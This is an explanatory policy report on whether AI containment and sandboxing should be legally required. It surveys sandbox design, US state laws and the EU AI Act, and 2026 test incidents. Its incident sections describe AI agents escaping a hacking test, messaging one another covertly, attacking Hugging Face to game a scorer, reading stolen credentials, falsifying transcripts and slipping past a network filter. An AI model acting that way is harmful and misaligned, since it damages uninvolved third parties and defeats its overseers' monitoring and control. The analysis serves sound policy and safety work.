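# Mandatory and voluntary AI containment: who should be required to sandbox AI, and how the duty could be enforced

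## What AI containment is, and what making it compulsory would change

AI containment means limiting what an artificial intelligence system can run, access and change. Its main tool is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that enforces those limits and records what happens inside. Security engineers were already using sandboxes to hold untrusted programs, and AI companies now use them to test models and run the systems they sell. Containment also includes restricted permissions, monitoring, and the ability to stop a running system.

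Companies mostly decide for themselves how much to contain their AI systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) mainly criticizes this freedom in the United States, and proposes that the government define the hazards and outside examiners verify the safeguards. Pressure for such rules grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, blame that breach and others on large companies that skipped basic precautions while testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, on internet-connected systems. A containment mandate is a law that requires named parties to contain certain AI systems or activities. It would move some of these decisions from companies to a legislature or regulator.

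### One task inside a sandbox

A model is the trained part of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph or computer code. It cannot open a file on its own. An agent is a model joined to software, often called a harness, that passes the model's output to tools and feeds the results back to the model, so the system can work through many steps with little direction.

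Suppose an analyst at a retail company asks an agent to find out why the weekly sales report shows the wrong totals. The agent reads the report, writes a short program to recompute the figures, runs it, gets an error, corrects the program and tries again. Nobody reads the code before it runs. Akamai, a cloud company that sells a sandbox for agents, gives this lack of review as the reason for having one. A sandbox sets limits that the agent cannot change, whereas written instructions are unreliable because the model may ignore them or follow other instructions buried in the material it reads.

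In this case the sandbox lets the agent run programs only in Python and limits their memory and running time. The agent works on a copy of the report, and the original stays outside the sandbox. It can connect only to the company's sales database, using a single key that lets it read the sales figures but not change them and that expires the same evening. The analyst's own password never enters the sandbox. A log records every command, file change and connection, and the company stores the log where the agent cannot edit it.

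The analyst can stop the work by cancelling the task, the company's technical staff by withdrawing the key, and the cloud host by switching off the machine. A bipartisan US bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (a "shutdown order"), according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

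A sandbox can be strong in one part and weak in another. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a scheme that scores seven layers from 0 to 4 for strength: separation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, permitted actions and logs. A 1 means that the program could disregard the limit; a 2 means that the program cannot bypass it from inside, though an operator could reconfigure it; a 3 means that the core of the operating system enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place. The scheme dates only from March 2026 and is still under review, and its advocate runs a company in the industry. Still, it exposes a drafting problem, because two products sold as "sandboxed" may score 1 and 3 on the network layer, and a statute that required only "a sandbox" would accept both.

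Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a more formal definition. They describe a controlled environment for testing AI with mechanisms for "isolation, monitoring, intervention, and evidence capture", and write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

For the sales agent, U is the agent itself, E the files and database around it, B the boundary, C the inputs that a tester can vary, M the monitoring, I the means of intervening, A the preserved records and R the residual risk, which is whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls. A law could ensure that there is a boundary without ensuring monitoring, a means of intervening or preserved records. R also matters legally, because some risk always remains. A duty to contain is therefore most naturally a duty to meet a standard of isolation, monitoring and response, which is a much less harsh obligation than guaranteeing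 that nothing will ever get out.

### Degrees of isolation

The network setting has the largest effect on both the danger to outsiders and the agent's usefulness. The table applies three network settings to the sales task and similar work.

| Setting | What the agent can reach | Useful work it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Files that someone copied in beforehand | Queries to a live database, downloads of missing software, any use of an outside service |
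| A short list of permitted addresses | The sales database and, say, one approved source of software | Open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which sites will matter |
| Open internet with monitoring | Any public address, with a record of each connection | Long unattended runs, if a person must be ready to step in; tests of hacking skill, if no outsider's computer may be put at risk |

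An AI model often runs on a different machine from the code it writes, so a rule against network access would have to state whether it covers the code or the agent that connects to the model. In Akamai's product, for example, the generated code has no outside access by default, but the agent takes the results and connects to whichever model the customer has chosen. A developer testing its own model can avoid this difficulty by running everything inside one closed system.

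If containment uses a list of permitted addresses, somebody has to write the list and keep it current. The length of the list is a poor guide to how strict it is, because one address may let the agent read prices and another may let it place orders.

Monitoring an open connection can stop an incident only if someone notices the problem and responds in time. A log that nobody reads until later can only help investigators. McKinney and Python write that developers monitored their tests inadequately and so failed to detect most of the recent incidents until long afterwards.

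An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, recommends that models able to find and exploit software flaws be disconnected from the internet by default. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), the signatories accept that some models will stay connected, and want those models' permissions weighed against how unpredictable their behaviour is. Lawmakers who adopted this default would have to decide who may grant exceptions.

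### The other meaning of "sandbox"

Legislators also use "sandbox" to mean a regulatory sandbox, a public programme in which firms test products under close supervision for a limited time. Such a programme may involve no technical isolation. NTU, an American advocacy group, lists guidance, faster authorisation and targeted waivers of rules among the possible benefits to the firm.

The European Union's AI Act provides for programmes of this kind. A company can develop and test a system under a national authority's supervision. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it is exempt from administrative fines for breaches during that period, but it remains liable for damage to third parties. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that one of the 27 member states had a working programme in May 2026, when the EU's legislators provisionally agreed to postpone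 the deadline for setting them up from August 2026 to August 2027.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, goes further towards exemption. Under the text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive federal rules that hinder an AI product. The agency responsible for each rule would weigh the benefits against risks to health, safety, property and fair dealing. If an agency missed its deadline, the office could presume that the agency had no objection. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

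The bill could conflict with a containment mandate. Its waivers would cover agency rules, including rules that a statute expressly requires an agency to adopt. On that wording, if Congress told an agency to write containment standards, a company could apply to have them waived. A legislature that wanted both laws would need to exclude containment standards from the waivers.

### The parties

A developer trains a model, as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol. A deployer, here the retail company, uses an AI system in its own business or product. The user, here the analyst, is the person or organisation that sets the task. An evaluator, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is an outside body that tests a model's abilities or safety. A cloud host, such as Akamai, rents out the computers the system runs on.

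Definitions of these roles vary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines deployers as organisations that serve models or applications to end users. Under that definition, a retailer that runs an agent only in its back office might count as a user, in which case a duty on "deployers" would not cover it. OpenAI's proposal avoids this gap by asking governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

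One organisation can also hold several roles. A developer that gives its own staff an unreleased model (internal deployment) is developer, deployer and user at once. In other cases, the roles are split between organisations. Anthropic ran some of its tests in a testing partner's environment, which InfoCom reports was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Akamai tells customers that they are responsible for what their agents do, but its terms do little to settle who is responsible to an injured third party who never agreed to them.

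### From a company's own rule to a licence

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are the ends of a scale. The most voluntary form is an internal policy, which a company writes, applies and can rewrite without telling anyone. If the company makes the same commitments publicly, outsiders can compare them with what it does. American policy under President Trump has relied mainly on such pledges from industry and on executive orders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and by mid-October 2026 Congress had passed no federal AI law.

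A condition in a contract or grant binds whoever takes the money. Such conditions can be demanding, as weapons buying shows. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points out that a new weapon must pass procurement standards, safety reviews and independent tests before it reaches the field, and that AI has no equivalent. The weakness of these conditions is that they don't bind a company that doesn't want the money.

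The next kind of duty is to publish a safety plan. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with civil penalties for noncompliance (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Anthropic's draft federal bill would also require the largest developers to publish safety plans, and would add regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Publishing a plan lets outsiders see it but does not by itself make it strict.

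If containment is compulsory, the law sets the standard, either in detail ("no internet connection during tests of hacking ability") or in general terms. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators favour a duty of care for AI firms. A general duty like this adapts to new technology, but a company may find out only after the event, from a regulator or a court, whether its sandbox was good enough.

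A licensed activity is unlawful until a regulator approves it, whereas under every other arrangement on the scale a company may go ahead unless it breaks a rule. *The AI regulator's toolbox* distinguishes licences for organisations from licences for particular training runs. Licences for training runs would involve the regulator far more often.

These steps measure how much the law controls a company's decisions, not how safe the result is. A strict contract condition that the buyer inspects may well contain AI more effectively than a statutory duty that nobody checks.

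### Penalties and liability

A civil penalty is a sum of money that a regulator or court can impose for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. A criminal penalty, such as a fine or imprisonment, requires a conviction. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else. Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. If the retailer's agent escaped from a well-built, closely monitored sandbox and damaged a supplier's records, the supplier would probably lose a negligence claim but win a strict liability claim.

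Researchers at interface, a European think tank, write that nobody has yet clearly adapted the "reasonable care" standard to AI agents, so the outcome of a negligence claim is hard to predict. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jon Truby and his co-authors argue that strict liability would act as an outright ban on developing systems that are hard to test. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) contrasts the threat of lawsuits with the opposite approach, in which a company gains immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. A legislature could also offer immunity in return for containment, without making containment compulsory.

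### The order of decisions

Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to decide which harm they want to address before choosing a tool or a target. For containment, that means asking whether voluntary practice leaves a harm that a duty would prevent, and then whether existing law already deals with it. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) argues that any new legislation should focus on gaps in existing law.

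If a gap remains, the drafter has to define which systems or activities need containing, and how tightly. The choice of who is bound should come after that, because the party best placed to isolate a model under test may have no control over an agent in a shop's back office. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting from whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, but concede that people will disagree about who that is. The authorities also need a way to find the deployments the law covers.

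Inspection and penalties come next. Curl and Rozenshtein ask whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency has the power, skill and budget to enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are enough to deter violations. A regulator can check with fair confidence that a test machine has no network connection. It is much harder to establish whether a company's staff read their logs attentively, and a duty that depends on this may need rewriting before penalties are set. The remaining question is how to divide the costs of sandboxes, inspectors and damage among developers, their customers, taxpayers and the people whose systems an agent harms.

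## Deciding whether voluntary containment is enough

A legal duty to contain AI is worth having only if companies would otherwise contain it too loosely. Unusually direct evidence on this came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. In each case, the developer or a contractor it had picked was responsible for isolating the model.

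### The Hugging Face breach

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI had a sound reason to run the tests with the models' usual protections off. A developer needs to know how well a model can hack before choosing safeguards for release, and testing a model that refuses to hack reveals little about that. The sandbox had to make up for the missing protections. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" from which the models could reach only an internal service for installing software. Leaving out the company's automatic monitors was less defensible, since watching a model need not change what the test measures. These monitors read a model's chain of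 thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 26, reports that the company already ran them on most of its internal coding agents but not on these tests.

Agents used previously unknown flaws in the internal service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had set each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

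The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had been given tasks that ExploitGym's makers had accidentally made impossible, and METR concludes that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to evade, so the attack didn't help them. Some agents wrote in their notes that the attack was outside their task. Some of these stopped, but others went ahead anyway.

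According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, which had informed the police but could not tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd use of credentials on July 19, and on July 20 its staff connected this with Hugging Face's announcement. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI said in a security conference talk that it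 learned it was the attacker when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios reports that responders traced a June 27 security alert to the message board, and the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service. The security team rebuilt the service and let testing resume, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

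What the public knows about these failures comes mostly from OpenAI. Three outside investigators spent six days at the company, which gave them over a thousand complete records of agents' work. Because of the volume, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered, which excluded the warnings in May and the later break-in to its own systems. Greenblatt notes that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where marked. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also concedes that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting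 decisions. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides very little evidence on whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### The test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

The other three companies' incidents happened in tests built or run by Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, and the models did not have to break out of containment. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration errors that left a route to the internet open, and Irregular has described Google's case as the same problem.

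| Developer | When it happened | How it came to light | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| Anthropic, three cases | April at the earliest | Anthropic's own review, July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August, while collecting records for METR | September |
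| Meta | Not public | A press report, which Meta confirmed | Early August |
| Google | May | Irregular told the affected developers in late July | September 18, after a press report |

Anthropic moved fastest once it started looking. It began a review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, and searched 141,006 test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. In one, a model took login credentials from a company and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

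The first search missed a case from January. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and reported no further incidents of similar severity. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Anthropic published this correction without being forced to, which counts in favour of the voluntary system, but for at least a month the public had only the earlier, more reassuring explanation.

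The Information, a news site, reported Meta's case before the company confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). Google's case took longer to become public. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the incident only after The Wall Street Journal wrote about it, some seven weeks after Irregular had told developers of the problem. Google argued that it didn't need to announce anything because the model had stopped before doing further damage and the safety checks had worked. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google did notify authorities. Whether any law required a report is a separate question. Anthropic decided that the public should know about a very similar incident within a week, and both companies were free to decide as they did.

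Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in tests before release. Irregular also said it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached. The Record quotes a professor who thought this could mislead, since Irregular's customers are the AI developers and the systems the models entered belonged to other people.

There are probably more cases of agents going wrong than these. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and that the group wants developers to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst.

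### What the companies did of their own accord

OpenAI announced the most extensive changes. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. After an alert of the most severe kind, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

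Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review found the first suspicious records. It has since set requirements for outside firms that test its unreleased models without safeguards. Its agreement with METR is broader than the one METR had with OpenAI. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend.

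No regulator ordered any of this, but by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The prospect of legal trouble may therefore explain some of the effort.

AI companies made broader promises in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to do the same. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Ignoring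 the accord is not in itself illegal, and the accord is too new to have a track record.

Anthropic's older promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, does have a track record. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still halted its hacking tests five months later, so dropping the pledge did not rule out every pause. But the change shows that a company can withdraw such a commitment when keeping it would hurt its business.

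The evidence on OpenAI's newer promises is mixed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and then said it would pause other training and tool-using work on its most capable models. But the agent got out less than a month after the company had announced tighter network isolation.

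### The case for a mandate

The main argument against relying on voluntary containment is that a model's escape harms people who had no say in how tightly it was contained. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which many other advocacy groups also signed, points out that OpenAI set the test's objectives, designed its environment and controlled its safeguards, while outsiders bore the risk. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. OpenAI's agents also got into a customer's application at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and used accounts on several other services. None of those affected had agreed to take part in a test.

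Economics suggests that a company will spend too little on preventing harm to others. Lawsuits could correct this if victims knew whom to sue, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion, and Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. In such cases the developer holds nearly all the evidence, so the argument that companies will underspend on prevention is stronger for AI testing than for many industrial accidents.

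Supporters of a mandate also argue that competition discourages caution, because a developer that pauses loses time while its rivals may continue. OpenAI wrote in July that its strict new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic's February policy explicitly tied its willingness to pause to its lead over competitors. A law that applied to every developer at once would put careful developers at less of a disadvantage, and Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing development.

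The incidents only weakly support this second argument. Anthropic blames its cases on a misunderstanding with Irregular about whether the machines were online. OpenAI describes warnings that did not reach the right people. Neither company has said that it skipped a check to keep up with a rival, and a firm with no competitors could have made both mistakes. Competition is more clearly relevant to how long each company will keep its expensive new controls.

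Voluntary action also leaves out companies that decline to join. Public Citizen points out that the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, cannot compel a company to take part or hold it to account when it fails. In its letter, the coalition asks Congress for an investigation and "risk-based guardrails", but does not specify what a containment standard should require.

### The case against a mandate

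Companies reacted within weeks, while Congress has not yet passed a law. Anthropic stopped its tests within a day of starting its review. OpenAI reorganised its research and published a long technical account about five weeks after it admitted responsibility. A regulator would have struggled to draft a standard in that time.

This is a fair point about repair, but a mandate is mostly meant to prevent the first accident, and the companies have done poorly at that. OpenAI had been collecting warnings since May. No one read the record of Anthropic's January case until August, or that of its April case until July. Both companies began serious reviews only after an incident forced them to. An outside victim had already gone public when OpenAI made the connection, and OpenAI's admission then prompted Anthropic's review.

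A second objection is that rules would freeze a practice that is still changing. Before July, OpenAI treated an internal software service as a safe opening in an otherwise closed environment, and a standard written in the spring might well have endorsed that design. Monitoring methods are also unsettled. Anthropic tested its new chain-of-thought monitors on the records of its own incidents, and they missed the most worrying one because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A statute that prescribed this type of monitor would have approved a tool that failed. The objection is strong against detailed technical rules but much weaker against a duty to check that a test machine is offline before the test begins, which will make sense for as long as such machines exist.

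Some critics fear that restrictions would hamper defenders, and Hugging Face's experience shows how this could happen. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. The company said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The filters restricted what a model would answer, whereas containment limits what a system can reach, and a rule confined to developers' test environments would not have affected Hugging Face. But if a broader law required every model with strong hacking skills to stay off the internet, security teams could lose tools that need a live connection to the systems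 they protect.

Testing raises a similar problem, because developers could no longer measure what the underlying model can do if a law required all the protections of a commercial product during every test. The law would have to allow tests without those protections and require stronger isolation and monitoring instead.

Critics could also argue that penalties discourage candour. Anthropic searched 481 million records for further evidence of its own failures, and it might have searched less thoroughly if every discovery had carried a fine. METR worries about scaring off developers for a similar reason. How much this matters depends on how a law treats companies that report their own failures, though a duty to keep records and report would at least make it harder for them to avoid looking for problems.

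### What a duty would have changed

If a law in June 2026 had required only that developers test dangerous models in a sandbox, it would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI would have complied, because it already had a sandbox, which it says it had "tested and validated". The agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, and the company could have cited its compliance afterwards. Supporters of a mandate therefore cannot treat the breach as proof that compulsory sandboxes would have prevented it. OpenAI's existing precautions also do not prove that the law had nothing to add, as opponents might claim.

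Other duties would have done more, and the two groups of incidents respond to different ones.

| Duty | The Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Use a sandbox | No change, since OpenAI had one | Little change, since Anthropic believed the machines were offline |
| Check for internet access before each test | Probably little, since the direct connection was already closed | Would very likely have found the open connection |
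| Monitor tests as they run | An alert more than a day before the breach, on OpenAI's estimate | Earlier discovery, though one type of monitor would have missed the worst case |
| Stop after an unexplained alert | Could have halted the test on June 27 | No effect without monitoring to raise the alert |

The second row has the strongest support. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it acknowledged in its July account that carefully checking every connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. Such a check takes few resources compared with most of what developers do, and an inspector could repeat it.

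OpenAI's estimate about monitoring deserves more caution. It describes how the company's August system would have performed in July, and by August investigators had learned what to look for. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the estimate, because METR's inquiry did not cover the safeguards. OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of the commercial ChatGPT product. This suggests developers could keep some protections on during tests, but they would first have to find out which ones distort the measurement.

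OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on June 27. Responders investigated its alert but decided that the test could continue. A law requiring companies to "respond appropriately" to alerts would still have left that decision to them. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is better because the activity stops by default unless someone can show that the alert was false. For now, that is a company rule, which OpenAI can relax whenever the interruptions become too disruptive. Putting this default into law would have been more likely to protect Hugging Face than any requirement to own a sandbox.

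## Checking what the law already requires

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on frontier models, but none expressly requires developers to isolate a model while testing it. The three states require developers to publish a safety plan and report certain incidents. The EU also requires them to reduce serious risks, but largely lets them choose how. Older laws on hacking and negligence apply to AI companies as well, but only after something has gone wrong.

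### California's SB 53

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents escaped. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

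AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, keeps unreleased models from being stolen and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to containment. A developer could meet it by promising to keep its test machines offline, but could also meet it by describing a monitoring programme without mentioning networks.

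The words "comply with" make the plan legally binding. A developer that publishes a promise to disconnect its test machines and then leaves one online has broken the law. If it had promised only to "manage risks appropriately", leaving the machine online probably would not be a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguely. They can also weaken a promise later without anyone's approval, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

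The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A break-in that takes another company a few weeks to repair is far below the thresholds for harm.

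The Act also leaves "internal use" undefined, so the term may not cover a hacking test. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, and a developer could argue that testing an unfinished model is part of development. The better reading includes tests, because a model can get around oversight in a test as easily as in routine work, but a drafter could remove the doubt by naming tests explicitly.

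SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law sets no minimum for these assessments, so a company that assesses this risk less thoroughly has less to report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* says that amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The insurance publisher IRMI says the act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a Californian company cannot avoid it by keeping its laboratories in California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the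 Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10.

RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also lets a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, which could help New York adapt its requirements faster than a state that must pass a new law each time. For now, the Act lets developers choose their own containment measures.

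Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, as closely following the other two. The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit. Both the audits and the duty to have a framework begin on January 1, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Auditors must examine the company's internal controls and assess whether it substantially complies with the Act. An auditor could therefore discover that a developer's test machines were online despite a commitment in its framework to keep them offline. If the framework never mentioned isolation, the auditor would have much less to object to.

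Summaries of the Illinois law give different start dates for incident reporting. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 1, 2028, while a sheet from the software distributor Carahsoft gives January 1, 2027. A developer that prepares for the earlier date will be ready in either case.

There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safeguards and the government checks their claims. But it adds that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Otherwise, the state will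 have let companies design their own safeguards without getting the evidence it expected in return.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the models against cyberattack. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

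The duty to mitigate comes closer to requiring containment than anything else in the four laws. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, makes this duty more specific in its chapter on safety and security. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that this chapter lists cyber offences by a model among the systemic risks that providers must address. OpenAI has signed the code. A signatory that ran a skilled hacking model on a badly isolated network would struggle to show that it had addressed this risk.

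The code is voluntary, however, and a company that hasn't signed it can try to show compliance another way. Article 55 also does not explicitly require isolation, so a regulator would have to argue from the general duty that a particular sandbox was inadequate.

A bigger problem is which models the Act covers. It essentially applies to models placed on the EU market. Some lawyers argue that a model intended for that market must comply from the start of its development. If they are right, the Act would cover tests run before release. It is less certain to cover a research model that the company never means to sell, however dangerous the model is.

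### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

In July 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. Their analysis applies to all three laws because each uses the same definition of a "critical safety incident".

Most of the definition requires physical or catastrophic harm. Theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, is reportable only if someone dies or is injured, and so is losing control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk has to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. None of this happened at Hugging Face.

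The only category left covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Investigators have since established that some agents falsified their transcripts, which makes deception much easier to show. The exception for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to measure how well models hack practice programs rather than whether they would deceive the company.

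The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena stress that the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far less than the mass harm SB 53 describes. A prosecutor could answer that the Act specifically lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a possible cause of catastrophe, and that about 700 agents took part in one. Both positions are defensible, so a company that preferred not to disclose the breach could have obtained legal advice supporting that choice.

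Another difficulty is that SB 53 requires reports only about models above the 10²⁶ threshold. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public data do not show whether the research model that did most of the damage exceeds it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but it was responsible for only a small share of the activity.

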